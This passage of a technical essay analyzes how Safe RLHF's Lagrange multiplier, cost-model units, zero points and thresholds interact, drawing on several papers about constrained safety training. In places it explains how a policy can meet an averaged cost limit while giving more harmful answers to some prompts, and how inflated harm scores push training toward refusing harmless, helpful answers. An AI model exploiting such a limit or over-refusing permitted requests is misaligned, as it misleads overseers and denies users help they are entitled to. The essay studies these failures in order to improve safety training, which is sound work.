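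How much this matters depends on how quickly λ can move away from a poor starting value. For small steps, the update lowers 1/λ by about α times the violation. With the first round's α of 0.01 and a steady violation of 1, λ takes about 50 updates to rise from 1 to 2, but about 500 to rise from 0.1 to 0.2. A starting value that is too low for the cost scale therefore takes much longer to correct.

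The logarithmic update also keeps λ above zero, even when the limit doesn't bind and the correct multiplier is zero. If the average cost stays one unit below the threshold, a multiplier that starts at 1 is still about 0.09 after 1,000 updates. That 0.09 is left over from the starting value and doesn't measure the price of harm.

### The division by 1 + λ

Even with a well-chosen starting value, Safe RLHF still depends partly on the cost unit because it divides by 1 + λ. This division makes the weights on reward and cost 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ), which add up to one and so stop a large multiplier from producing very large updates. But the balance between reward and cost still depends on λ, so the division does not cancel the multiplier's effect, whereas dividing by the spread did in Han's experiments.

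Changing the multiplier λ shifts the balance between the scores and the KL penalty, whose effective coefficient is β(1 + λ)/2. Dai and colleagues set β to 0.1 in all three rounds, so this coefficient is 0.05 when λ is 0, 0.1 when it is 1 and 0.15 when it is 2. As λ rises, training keeps the model closer to its starting point.

The multiplier λ at the end of such a run is the shadow price in a textbook problem with that effective coefficient. But the coefficient depends on λ, so a run with a different threshold solves a different problem. In the worked example, a threshold of −1 gives a multiplier of 0.739 and an effective coefficient of 0.869. Loosening the threshold to 0 lowers these to 0.5 and 0.75. This weakens the KL penalty too, and the shadow price at −1 doesn't include that effect.

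The rule that λ becomes λ/a fails here as well. Doubling the cost and the threshold should halve the multiplier from 0.739 to 0.369, but it falls to 0.342. The smaller multiplier lowers the effective KL coefficient from 0.869 to 0.671, which lowers the multiplier a little further. The product for the named pair falls from 2.96 to 2.74.

With more than two responses, the policy changes too. Suppose there is a third response M, a partial answer with R = 1.5 and C = 0, and the starting model gives each response a third of the time. Under the textbook problem, doubling the cost and the threshold has no effect on the policy. Under Safe RLHF's version, the same doubling raises the share of M from 34.6% to 37.5% and lowers the share of A from 7.7% to 6.3%, with the average cost exactly at the limit both times. Changing only the unit should not affect the policy at all. The changes here are small,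 though with a β of 0.1 they might be smaller or larger depending on the responses available.

Two other features of the method complicate comparisons between rounds. Dai and colleagues add a term that keeps the model good at reproducing its original instruction-following data. They don't divide this term by 1 + λ, so its weight relative to R − λC also grows with the multiplier. The term's coefficient was 8 in the first round, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. They also measure each round's KL penalty from the model that the previous round produced. Even if the cost scale had stayed constant, equal multipliers in two rounds would not have meant equal prices of harm.

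### Multipliers in published work

Published multipliers range from below 0.1 to 30. The largest are in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025), which replaces the comparison-trained cost model with a classifier that estimates the probability that a response is unsafe and uses it as the cost. The method applies a penalty only when the average cost is over the limit. The weight on that penalty could vary between 3 and 10 in one experiment and was fixed at 30 in another.

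| Work | Multiplier | Cost score | Threshold | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | 1, 0.5 and 1 at the start of the three rounds | Unbounded, from comparisons and safety labels | 0, −3 and −3 | 0.1, split between reward and cost |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.75 in one illustrated run | Beaver cost model with the sign reversed | Margin over the starting model, from −1.4 to 5.4 across runs | 0.1 in the win-rate comparisons |
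| Chittepu and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.6 | Unbounded, from comparisons | −4 | Not reported |
| Chittepu and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-3B | 2.0 | Unbounded, from comparisons | 0.8 | Not reported |
| Pandit and colleagues | 3 to 10, or fixed at 30 | Probability from 0 to 1 | 0.5 counts as the safety boundary | Penalty included |

The weight depends on the units of cost, so a weight 50 times as large does not mean that Pandit and colleagues value safety 50 times as highly as Chittepu and colleagues did with Llama. On a cost scale from 0 to 1, a weight of 30 means that the worst possible response loses at most 30 reward points compared with the best. If the same classifier reported percentages, the equivalent weight would be 0.3. Pandit and colleagues' theoretical guarantee also depends on these units. To keep the average cost within ε of the limit, the weight must be at least the largest possible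 reward divided by ε, which is an amount of reward per unit of cost.

No single factor could convert their weight to the scale of the other papers, because the classifier passes its unbounded score through the logistic function. Where the classifier is undecided, one unit of that score changes the probability by about a quarter, so a weight of 30 corresponds to about 7.5 per unit. At a score of 4, where the classifier is 98% sure that the response is unsafe, the same weight corresponds to only 0.53 per unit. The penalty therefore hardly distinguishes between two clearly unsafe responses.

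Comparing weights makes sense within a single set of scores. Pandit and colleagues found that weights between 3 and 10 still left many answers to jailbreak prompts (inputs written to get around a model's safeguards) on the unsafe side of the boundary. With a weight of 30, every answer was on the safe side, but many were much less helpful. Both experiments used the same cost and reward models, so the larger weight was a heavier penalty.

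The thresholds in the table are as hard to compare as the multipliers. Chittepu and colleagues chose −4 for Llama because the starting model already had a low average cost, and a more permissive 0.8 for Qwen. A cost model trained only on comparisons has no natural zero. If a separate cost model scored each language model's responses, the gap between the two thresholds could come largely from the cost models' different zero points. The multipliers of 0.6 and 2.0 don't show which model faced the stricter limit.

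In a further experiment, Chittepu and colleagues kept Llama's responses and scores the same and changed only the threshold, which greatly affected the multiplier. Without any penalty, the responses their method selected had an average cost of −3.50, so a threshold of −3 required no penalty and the multiplier was zero. The multiplier was 0.066 at −3.5, 0.605 at −4 and 1.662 at −4.25, then rose about tenfold to 17.373 at −4.5. At −5, no selection from the sampled responses could meet the threshold.

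These figures are also deliberately high. The researchers resampled their 2,000 calibration prompts 10,000 times, computed a multiplier for each resample and used the 97.5th percentile, in case deployment prompts differed from the calibration set. Another team with the same scores and threshold could reasonably report a smaller multiplier.

Copying a multiplier from one project to another is therefore risky, especially for methods that keep it fixed. Wei and colleagues criticize an earlier analysis of such a method because its guarantees depend on the gap between the multiplier in use and the optimal one, and that gap can be arbitrarily large. In the worked example, training on R − 0.775C gives response A 25% of the time. With the same weight, the share falls to 1.5% if the costs are twice as large and rises to 61% if they are half as large. In Dai and colleagues' comparison, the fixed weights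 that did best were 1 and 2, but these are also specific to that experiment's reward and cost models.

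## How far safety labels fix the zero point

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine where zero falls on the cost scale, so Safe RLHF uses crowdworkers' safety labels to set it. Dai and colleagues designed the cost model's training loss so that unsafe responses should score above zero and safe ones below it.

### Two kinds of judgment in one loss

Each training example is a pair of responses to one prompt. Call the response that annotators judged more harmful y₁ and the other y₂. Each response also has a label s, which is +1 for unsafe and −1 for safe. Leaving aside the penalty on large scores, the loss for the pair is

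−ln σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − ln σ(s₁·C(y₁)) − ln σ(s₂·C(y₂))

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on the difference between the scores. The other two depend on where each score lies relative to zero. They shrink as an unsafe response's score rises or a safe response's score falls.

Dai and colleagues interpret the label terms as comparisons too. They imagine a response y₀ that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that y is more harmful than y₀ is σ(C(y) − 0) = σ(C(y)). Labeling a response unsafe therefore amounts to judging it more harmful than this imaginary y₀.

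A small example shows how safety labels remove the free offset. Suppose y₁ is unsafe and scores +2, while y₂ is safe and scores −1. The comparison term is 0.05 and the label terms are 0.13 and 0.31, for a total loss of 0.49. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the comparison term unchanged, but the safe response now scores +4, which raises its label term from 0.31 to 4.02.

The labels also give every prompt the same zero point, which is the border between safe and unsafe responses. That border may represent different amounts of harm for different prompts, because annotators call a response unsafe if it poses a risk in any of the 14 categories, from offensive language to terrorism.

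A pair of responses fixes the zero point more firmly when one is safe and the other unsafe, because the labels push their scores to opposite sides of zero. When both are safe, the labels push both scores down without showing where the boundary between safe and unsafe lies. The share of pairs with two safe responses rose from 41% in the first round of Safe RLHF to 83% in the third, while the share with one of each fell from 15% to 11%. For most prompts, the position of the zero point therefore depended on what the network had learned from other prompts.

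### What the accuracy figures show

Dai and colleagues report how often each cost model picked the more harmful response in a pair and how often its score fell on the correct side of zero:

| Cost model | Ranking accuracy | Safety classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74.47% | 95.62% |
| Round 2 | 76.07% | 84.54% |
| Round 3 | 74.17% | 85.88% |
| Unified, all rounds | 70.44% | 85.83% |

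The ranking figures may be close to the best possible. If the 66.53% agreement on safety is between pairs of annotators who are equally reliable and make independent errors, each annotator matches the majority view about 79% of the time, so a cost model that always predicted the majority view would also score about 79% against individual judgments.

Classification accuracy fell by 11 percentage points after the first round. By then the responses came from a safer model, the prompts included deliberate attacks, and the training loss included a penalty on large scores. The published figures don't show which change mattered most.

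An accuracy of 86% is also less impressive when most responses are safe. In the third round's preference data, about 89% of the responses in the pairs were labeled safe. If the test data had the same mix, a model that called every response safe would have been right more often than the cost model, without identifying any unsafe ones. Overall accuracy can therefore hide many errors on unsafe responses.

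Neither ranking accuracy nor safety-classification accuracy tests the scale of the cost scores. Multiplying every cost by ten would leave the ranking of each pair and the sign of each cost unchanged.

### Can comparisons push a safe response above zero?

Pandit and colleagues argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. In their example, both responses are safe, but annotators always judge the second more harmful. The first response's score stays at −0.9. The second response's final score depends on how strongly the comparisons push it up and its safe label pushes it down.

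The answer depends on how often each judgment counts. With K responses to a prompt there are K(K − 1)/2 possible pairs, and the example sets that number of comparisons against K labels. Five responses give ten comparisons and five labels, a ratio of two to one. The second response's score C then settles where the two pushes balance:

σ(C) = 2·(1 − σ(C + 0.9))

The solution is about 0.12, so the cost model would classify a safe response as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues conclude that the problem is structural and gets worse with more responses, because the ratio of comparisons to labels keeps growing.

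But the published Safe RLHF loss doesn't count the judgments this way. It attaches both labels to every pair, so a response's label counts once for each comparison that includes the response. Dai and colleagues collected three to six responses per prompt, which means that each label counts two to five times if every pair is used. The ratio is always one to one, and the balance becomes

σ(C) = 1 − σ(C + 0.9)

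The solution is exactly −0.45, so the response stays on the safe side of zero, halfway between zero and the other response's score. Pandit and colleagues reproduce the per-pair loss elsewhere in their paper, but their example doesn't use its weighting.

More generally, if every response to a prompt is labelled safe, the labels are consistent and the scores can vary freely, no response can settle at a score of zero or more. Suppose the highest score were zero or more. Each comparison would push it up by at most 1/2, while the safe label in the same pair would push it down by at least 1/2. The two could balance only if all the scores were zero, and then the response judged least harmful would still move down.

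The example also depends on holding the first response at −0.9. If both scores can move, both fall without limit, because lowering the first response's score improves the fit to both its label and the comparison. With the penalty weight of 0.01 that Dai and colleagues used in later rounds, the two scores settle at −5.45 and −2.51. Even with two comparisons for every label, as in the original example, the second response would settle at about −1.9.

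A real network cannot adjust each score separately, and it may still score safe responses above zero for other reasons, such as alarming keywords. The five-response example does not show that the loss itself causes this.

Comparisons between safe responses can also loosen the constraint. In the calculation with both scores free, two responses with the same safe label end up 2.94 units apart. If the policy switches from the higher-cost response to the lower-cost one, its average cost falls as though it had become much safer. It can then give more harmful responses to other prompts and still meet the limit.

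Dai and colleagues tried dropping the comparisons and using the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost. In GPT-4's evaluations, harmlessness improved much less than with the combined model. Dai and colleagues conclude that comparisons give the policy a direction to move in and labels indicate when it has moved far enough.

### The score as a log-odds

The labels could also give the cost score a unit. If the cost model learned only from labels, its best-fitting score for a response would be the log-odds of an unsafe label. A score of 0 would mean a 50% chance of an unsafe label, and a score of −3 would mean a 4.7% chance.

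Adding the comparisons disturbs this scale whenever they imply a different distance between two responses than the labels do. Suppose each of two responses has a 5% chance of an unsafe label, but 90% of annotators judge the first to be more harmful. Fitting the labels alone would give both responses a cost of −2.94, while fitting the comparisons alone would put their costs 2.20 apart. Minimizing the combined loss gives costs of −2.37 and −4.22, which correspond to 8.6% and 1.4% chances of an unsafe label.

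The average of these two chances is still 5%, because a comparison pushes the two scores equally hard in opposite directions. But the average score drops from −2.94 to −3.30, even though the responses are no safer. The combined score is therefore only a rough log-odds, and the average cost can change while the rate of unsafe labels stays the same.

The penalty on large scores distorts the scale further. If every annotator labels a response safe and its score is fitted to the safety label alone, the score would fall without limit if there were no penalty. With a penalty weight of μ, it stops where σ(C) = −μC. At a weight of 0.01 it stops at −3.36, which implies a 3.4% chance of an unsafe label even though no annotator would give one. At a weight of 0.02 it stops at −2.82.

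### What a threshold of −3 means

A new cost model was trained for each of the three rounds, and the thresholds were 0, −3 and −3 in turn, so even the two thresholds of −3 don't necessarily represent the same standard.

If scores were fitted to labels alone, a threshold of −3 would be close to the lowest possible average at the later rounds' penalty weight of 0.01, and doubling the weight would make it unreachable. Real cost models can give safe responses much lower scores because comparisons spread the scores out. But the calculation shows how much the strictness of −3 depends on a training setting unrelated to harm.

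It is tempting to read −3 as a limit of 4.7% on harmful responses. Even if every score were a perfectly calibrated log-odds, this would be wrong, because the constraint averages the scores before anyone converts them into probabilities. The table gives four imaginary policies:

| Scores of the policy's responses | Average cost | Rate of unsafe labels | Meets a threshold of −3? |
|---|---|---|---|
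| All −3 | −3 | 4.7% | Yes |
| 70% at −6, 30% at +4 | −3 | 29.6% | Yes |
| 80% at −6, 20% at +4 | −4 | 19.8% | Yes |
| All −2 | −2 | 11.9% | No |

The last policy breaks the limit, yet it produces fewer unsafe responses than two of the policies that meet it. Very low scores on some responses can offset high scores on clearly harmful ones, even though lowering a score from −6 to −10 barely changes the chance of an unsafe label.

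Real cost scores vary enough for this to matter. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, trained models with several fixed values of λ on pairs of responses ranked by R − λC. They then sampled five responses to each of 2,000 test prompts and scored them with a publicly released cost model. The last column below is an estimate that assumes the reported spreads are standard deviations and the scores follow a bell curve.

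| Model | Average cost and spread | Estimated share above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver-v1, from the first round of Safe RLHF | −11.64 ± 10.14 | 13% |
| Liu and colleagues, λ = 1 | −9.47 ± 12.41 | 22% |
| Liu and colleagues, λ = 0.4 | −0.58 ± 16.70 | 49% |

Liu and colleagues considered λ = 0.4 optimal because it gave the highest reward among the models that met their threshold of 0. They noted that this model gave more harmful responses than the one trained with λ = 1. If the estimate is roughly right, nearly half of the λ = 0.4 model's responses were on the unsafe side of 0, even though the model as a whole met the threshold.

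About one in eight Beaver-v1 responses probably scored above zero, even though the average score of −11.64, read as a log-odds, would imply fewer than one unsafe label per 100,000 responses. An operator who wants to limit the rate of harm therefore has to measure that rate directly.

### Thresholds without labels

Some later work keeps Safe RLHF's zero but drops the labels that define it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) trained their cost model on comparisons alone. They describe the label terms as artificially inflating the costs of harmful responses and deflating those of harmless ones. The terms do stretch the scale in this way, but they also fix the zero.

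Their method tests each trained model on held-out prompts and releases it only if a statistical upper bound on its average cost is within the limit. In 30 trials with a limit of 0, it never released a model that exceeded the limit. In single runs with stricter limits, both their method and Safe RLHF met −4 and −7, but only their method met −9 and −12.

These results concern the average cost score, and without safety labels, nothing in the training data makes zero the boundary between safe and unsafe. The statistical guarantee holds for whatever score the network learned, but it does not ensure any particular rate of harm.

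Relative claims are more reliable because they don't depend on where the zero lies. When GPT-4o-mini compared responses from the two methods on Llama-3.2-3B, it rated those from Chittepu and colleagues' method more harmless in 46% of cases and less harmless in 29%.

### Severity and the exchange rate with reward

Safe RLHF's labels are only "safe" or "unsafe", so they don't measure how far beyond the border a response lies. If every annotator labels both an insult and bomb-making instructions unsafe, the label terms push the two scores up in the same way. As with comparisons, the score also depends on how many annotators recognize the harm, so a subtly dangerous answer can score below an obvious insult. Comparisons can't correct that order, because the two responses answer different prompts.

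Pandit and colleagues, whose cost model also uses binary labels, acknowledge that such labels miss degrees of harm and suggest severity scales. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2025), a later dataset from the same line of work as Safe RLHF, labels harm by three severity levels, from minor to severe, and by 19 categories. These labels were used to train a severity-sensitive moderation model. The three levels only rank harms, so someone would have to decide how many minor harms equal a severe one before using the levels to set a price of harm.

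Safety labels also don't put harm and helpfulness on a common scale. At best, they make the cost equal to the log-odds of an unsafe label, while the reward keeps its own unit.

Even perfectly calibrated log-odds would be an awkward unit for penalizing harm. Lowering a response's score from 0 to −1 cuts the chance of an unsafe label from 50% to 27%, while lowering it from −3 to −4 cuts that chance from 4.7% to 1.8%. The multiplier gives both changes the same weight, although the first prevents about eight times as many unsafe responses.

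## How ordinary cost-model errors move the price

A cost model with a sensible zero point and unit can still score particular responses wrongly. It may miss a danger that takes expertise to recognize, or give a harmless answer a high score because it mentions poison. These errors change both the limit that training enforces and the multiplier, even if the policy never learns to exploit them.

### The hidden limit

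Let H(y) be the true harm of a response, measured on the cost model's own scale. The error for that response is C(y) − H(y). Call the average error over the policy's responses e. Then

E[C] = E[H] + e

and the limit E[C] ≤ t is the same as

E[H] ≤ t − e

The real limit is tighter than the stated one when the cost model overestimates harm (e is positive) and looser when it underestimates harm (e is negative). With a threshold of −1 and an average error of −0.5, the policy's true average cost can be −0.5 while the training log shows −1, which exactly meets the threshold.

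A cost-model error matters in proportion to how often the policy gives the affected response. An error of 10 units on a response given once in a thousand times moves the limit by 0.01. An error of half a unit on every refusal can move it by almost half a unit if the policy mostly refuses. The average error also changes as the policy changes, so a value measured on test data or on the starting model may be wrong for the trained policy.

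### How errors change the multiplier

When the cost model makes the same error e on every response, training solves the intended problem but limits the true cost to t − e instead of t. The multiplier λ is then the correct price for that shifted limit. Since the price rises as the limit tightens, overestimation raises λ and underestimation lowers it.

Errors that differ between responses are harder to interpret. The penalized score R − λC equals R − λH minus λ times the cost model's error on that response, so λ weights the error as heavily as the harm. The table uses the earlier example of a harmful answer A (R = 2, true cost +2) and a refusal B (R = 0, true cost −2), with a threshold of −1.

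| Error in the cost model | Share of A | True average cost | λ | λ × learned cost gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | −1 | 0.775 | 3.10 |
| Both scores 0.5 too low | 37.5% | −0.5 | 0.628 | 2.51 |
| Both scores 0.5 too high | 12.5% | −1.5 | 0.986 | 3.95 |
| A's score 1 too low | 33.3% | −0.67 | 0.898 | 2.69 |
| B's score 0.5 too high | 14.3% | −1.43 | 1.083 | 3.79 |
| B's score 1 too high | 0% | −2 | no finite value | – |

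When the cost model underestimates only A, the limit loosens but λ rises. The learned cost gap between A and B shrinks from 4 to 3, so holding A back takes a larger penalty per unit of cost. The total penalty on A relative to B still falls, from 3.10 to 2.69. Someone watching only λ would conclude that training was penalizing harm more heavily, when the policy was giving the harmful answer more often.

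Overestimating cost does the most damage when an answer is both harmless and helpful. For example, we can add a third response, D, which explains how forensic laboratories detect poison. It has a reward of 2 and a true cost of −2, and the starting model gives all three responses equally often. With an accurate cost model, the policy gives D 66% of the time and refuses 9% of the time, and λ is 0.243. If the word "poison" raises D's learned cost to +1, D's share falls to 23%, refusals rise to 69%, and λ rises to 1.040. The average reward drops from 1.82 to 0.61. The harmful answer's share also falls, from 25% to 8%, but much of the helpfulness is lost because the policy avoids D, which is harmless.

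### Underestimated harm in simulated robots

Measuring a hidden limit requires knowing the true cost, which is rarely possible with language models. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) measured it with simulated robots. In three navigation tasks, a robot had to reach a goal, push an object or press a button, and each collision added 1 to the true cost. They used the true costs to simulate comparisons and safety labels, then trained cost models only on those judgments. Every method was allowed 20,000 queries.

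Li and colleagues compared their own method, PbCRL, with PPO-BT and with training on the true costs. PPO-BT learned costs in the same way as Safe RLHF, from comparisons and safety labels together. Both learned cost models had a limit of 0, which was supposed to correspond to the true limit.

| | Goal | Push | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| True limit | 20 | 35 | 40 |
| True cost after training on true costs | 20.70 | 36.17 | 38.25 |
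| True cost with PPO-BT | 26.97 | 41.85 | 50.78 |
| Learned cost with PPO-BT | 0.12 | 1.62 | −0.51 |
| Accuracy of PPO-BT's cost model | 85% | 84% | 82% |
| True cost with PbCRL | 18.50 | 34.86 | 37.51 |
| Accuracy of PbCRL's cost model | 87% | 86% | 80% |

On Button, the PPO-BT policy met its learned limit but exceeded the true limit by 27%. On Goal, it was almost exactly at the learned limit and exceeded the true one by 35%. The Push result is less clear, because that policy also exceeded its learned limit. In three running tasks with a true limit of 5, PPO-BT's true costs were 5.58, 4.91 and 5.89. The differences from 5 were small compared with the variation between runs.

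A cost model's accuracy was a poor predictor of these failures. On Button, PbCRL's cost model was less accurate than PPO-BT's, yet only PbCRL kept the true cost under the limit.

Li and colleagues blame the shape of the learned scores. One collision often leads to others, so a few attempts have very high costs, which gives the true distribution a long right tail. The scores from PPO-BT were more symmetric. Suppose nine out of ten attempts have a true cost of 10 and the tenth has a true cost of 150. The average is 24, which is over a limit of 20. A cost model could score the nine at −3 and the tenth at +5, which ranks the attempts correctly and gives each score the right sign. But the learned average is −2.2, so the policy would count as safe during training.

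The compression more likely comes from training than from the Bradley-Terry formula, which doesn't require symmetric scores. A score difference of 5 predicts 99.3% agreement, so once the cost model ranks a disastrous attempt above a bad one by that much, widening the gap hardly improves the fit. The simulated judgments in the main experiments contained no mistakes, so there was no disagreement from which the model could learn how large the gap should be.

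The navigation tasks provide good evidence for this explanation. Li and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance between each set of learned costs and the true distribution, which reflects how much one distribution must be moved to match the other. On Goal, the distance was 42.7 for PPO-BT and 16.8 for PbCRL, and PbCRL was also closer on Push and Button. But in a driving task with a blocked road, the distances were almost identical (6.0 and 5.9). PPO-BT still exceeded the limit there and PbCRL did not, so the shape of the distribution cannot be the whole explanation.

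### The dead zone

PbCRL changes the part of the training loss that uses safety labels. For unsafe examples, it uses the loss −ln σ(C − δ), which pushes their scores above a positive number δ instead of just above zero. The loss for safe examples stays the same. Li and colleagues call the region between zero and δ a dead zone. Adding it raises the scores of unsafe examples, and therefore the average cost of any policy that produces them.

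The width of the dead zone strongly affected the results:

| Dead-zone width δ | True cost on Goal (limit 20) | Return on Goal | Accuracy on Goal | True cost on Push (limit 35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.05 | 24.55 | 84% | 42.50 |
| 0.1 | 27.46 | 24.79 | 85% | 40.26 |
| 1 | 18.50 | 23.41 | 87% | 34.86 |
| 2 | 16.49 | 22.51 | 88% | 30.91 |

A dead zone width δ of 1 worked best here, but δ is in the cost score's arbitrary units. If another cost model spread the same examples twice as far apart, a dead zone of 1 would be only half as wide relative to the scores. PbCRL also makes the unit less stable by adding a loss term that rewards variation in the scores, which is meant to give the policy a clearer signal. In the ten-attempt example, the disastrous attempt's score would have to rise by 22, to at least 27, to bring the learned average up to zero. The size of that increase could not be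 determined from the comparisons or labels.

Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone gives unsafe examples higher scores than the original loss would. Their proof covers a single freely adjustable score trained only on safety labels, and it doesn't show that the increase matches the true tail. The dead zone also moves the boundary between safe and unsafe. With δ = 1, a score fitted only to labels would reach zero when 41% of annotators called the response unsafe, compared with 50% in Safe RLHF. Part of PbCRL's benefit may therefore come from a deliberate overestimate that offsets the original underestimate.

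Lowering the threshold would be a simpler way to offset a known error. Li and colleagues tried this by training PPO-BT on Goal with targets of 18, 15 and 10 instead of 20. The true cost fell, but PbCRL balanced reward and safety better. We would expect this from the penalized score, since a new threshold can correct the average error but not errors that vary between responses.

### Matching the rate of violations

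PbCRL also adjusts the dead zone while the policy trains. It collects safety labels on a small batch of the policy's recent attempts and compares the share labeled unsafe with the share that the cost model scores above zero. It then changes δ to bring the two shares closer. The predicted share is a count that doesn't contain δ, so this step needs an approximation, which the paper doesn't explain.

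The advantage of comparing rates is that it uses labels from the current policy and doesn't depend on the unit of the cost score. Without this online stage, the true cost was 22.70 on Goal and 37.48 on Push, both over the limit. The fresh labels therefore seem to account for much of PbCRL's improvement.

The average can still be wrong when the rates match. In the ten-attempt example, the true and predicted violation rates are both 10%, so the method would detect no error, even though the true average is over the limit.

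Noisy judgments weaken PbCRL's advantage too. When Li and colleagues corrupted 10% of the preference labels on Goal, PbCRL's Wasserstein distance rose to 36.8, still well below PPO-BT's 60.1. With 30% corrupted, PbCRL did slightly worse than PPO-BT, at 82.8 compared with 79.6. The agreement rate among Safe RLHF's annotators suggests that each differed from the majority about 21% of the time, which is between these two levels. Human judgments of harm may therefore be noisy enough to remove most of this advantage.

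Li and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, using the Safe RLHF data. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained model's responses with those of the starting model:

| Method | Preferred for helpfulness | Preferred for harmlessness | Average learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reward alone | 72.5% | 60.7% | −0.57 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | −2.97 |
| PbCRL | 80.7% | 82.1% | −3.03 |

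PbCRL did better on harmlessness even though its average learned cost was almost the same as Safe RLHF's. But nobody knows the true costs of these responses, so the test cannot show whether Safe RLHF had underestimated harm or whether the dead zone corrected it. The case for heavy tails is also less direct for text, because one harmful answer doesn't lead to more harm the way one collision can lead to further collisions. It would still apply if a few answers were far more dangerous than the rest.

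### Overestimated harm and alarming words

The robot experiments also include a severe overestimate by an earlier method, RLSF. It learns to classify steps as safe or unsafe and counts the unsafe ones, so its learned cost is in roughly the same units as the true cost. On Goal, the learned cost averaged 89.52 and the true cost averaged 8.20, an error of about 81. The limit of 20 therefore became a hidden limit of about −61, which no robot could meet because it cannot have fewer than zero collisions. A standard multiplier update would keep raising λ here. The robot's return was 5.78, compared with 23.50 after training on the true costs.

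Han's limit on refusals failed for the same reason. The scorer overstated refusals, so meeting the limit would have required a true refusal rate of −6%.

The main evidence that harm scores for language models are overestimated comes from Pandit and colleagues. They argue that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words more than to the meaning of a response. They treated scores above 0.5 as unsafe. In one of their examples, someone asked for a good place to commit a murder, and the response was a refusal that suggested seeking help. Safe RLHF's cost model scored this refusal at 0.985, while their own classifier scored it at 0.076. In another, the prompt contained the word "crush" and the response gave advice on outselling competitors at a bake sale. The cost model scored this advice at 0.724, and their classifier scored it at 0.419.

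Some of these errors affect the order of the scores as well as which side of the boundary they fall on. The murder refusal scored higher than an answer about smuggling information past surveillance in a dystopian novel (0.839), even though human reviewers had labeled that answer unsafe. No rescaling that preserves order could create this reversal. The reviewers' label is debatable, though, because the answer suggested methods like coded messages in art. The examples are also hand-picked, and none changes a single word while keeping the meaning the same, which would test keyword sensitivity more directly.

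In a larger evaluation, Pandit and colleagues generated responses to 1,000 prompts with a Safe RLHF policy and scored them with both cost models. Human experts then judged the responses that each cost model had classified as safe:

| Cost model | Classified as safe | Confirmed safe by experts | Judged unsafe by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| Pandit and colleagues | 786 | 714 | 72 |

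At least 714 of the responses were safe by the experts' standard, so Safe RLHF's cost model must have classified at least 628 safe responses as unsafe. Despite this strictness, its approvals were only about as reliable as the new classifier's. Experts disagreed with 8.5% of the cost model's approvals and 9.2% of the classifier's. If a misplaced zero had been the only problem, hardly any of the 94 responses the cost model approved should have been unsafe, because they had the lowest scores.

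Pandit and colleagues also used XSTest, an outside benchmark with 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful prompts. The score, out of 1, weights acceptable answers to harmless prompts at 0.7 and correct refusals of harmful ones at 0.3. On the Safe RLHF policy's responses, Safe RLHF's cost model scored 0.07, the new classifier 0.91 and human reviewers 0.89.

This score appears to count how many responses the judge considers acceptable, without checking the judge's verdicts against human ones. Safe RLHF's cost model recognized only 14 correct refusals among 200 responses to harmful prompts, as it would if it classified nearly all of those responses as unsafe. If so, a cost model that classified everything as safe would score a perfect 1. That would also explain how the new classifier could score higher than the human reviewers. The Safe RLHF model's 0.07 is still evidence of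 overestimation, but the new classifier's 0.91 doesn't show that it recognizes harm.

A test on 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's test data is more informative because it measures both kinds of error. Safe RLHF's cost model flagged all 534 unsafe responses but accepted only 44 of the 466 safe ones. A version of the new classifier trained on Safe RLHF's data flagged 526 of the unsafe responses and accepted 444 of the safe ones.

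### A conflict with the original accuracy figures

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Dai and colleagues. In Pandit and colleagues' test, the cost model caught every unsafe response but accepted only 44 of 466 safe ones (9%), for an accuracy of 57.8%. Dai and colleagues reported an accuracy of 95.62% for their first-round cost model and about 85% for the later ones. About half of the responses in their first-round preference data were safe, much as in Pandit and colleagues' test. If their test data had the same mix, a cost model with 95.62% accuracy must have accepted at least 91% of safe responses.

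A difference in scale could explain much of this gap. Safe RLHF's cost scores are unbounded, with a boundary at zero, but the Safe RLHF scores that Pandit and colleagues print all lie between 0.58 and 0.99, and they don't explain why. The logistic function would turn zero into 0.5, so a cutoff of 0.5 would match the original boundary. Other conversions would move the boundary. For example, if a linear conversion turned −30 into 0 and +20 into 1, zero would become 0.6, and a cutoff of 0.5 would classify every response with an original score above −5 as unsafe.

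Other uses of the Beaver cost models also suggest that the zero point is not so badly placed. Judging by Liu and colleagues' scores, roughly 87% of Beaver-v1's responses were probably below zero. Dai and colleagues found that the starting model's scores fell almost evenly on either side of zero, which fits the crowdworkers' judgment that about half of its responses were harmful. The prompts differed from Pandit and colleagues', but probably not enough to explain the difference between 87% and 9%.

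Pandit and colleagues were also evaluating their own method. The 1,000 prompts came from the test portion of their data set, most of which a human expert wrote and labeled. The data set deliberately included harmless responses with alarming words. Under their labeling rule, any information that could help someone cause harm was unsafe, whatever the user's intention. Safe RLHF's annotators followed different guidelines, so some apparent errors may be differences in standards.

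The effect on the trained policy is another reason to doubt that Safe RLHF's cost model overestimated all costs uniformly. Pandit and colleagues replaced that model with their own and kept the method of adjusting λ. The share of responses that human evaluators judged safe rose from 64.0% to 75.3%. On JailbreakBench, an outside set of 200 jailbreak prompts, it rose from 57.0% to 71.0%, and the increase was similar when measured with WildGuard, an independent classifier. If the old cost model had simply scored everything too high, replacing it should have loosened the limit and made the policy less safe.

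The old cost model may have given some harmful answers lower scores than safe refusals, which would push the policy toward those answers. But replacing an unbounded score with a probability also changes the score's unit and the meaning of the threshold, so the new policy may have been safer partly because its threshold was stricter.

### Independent tests

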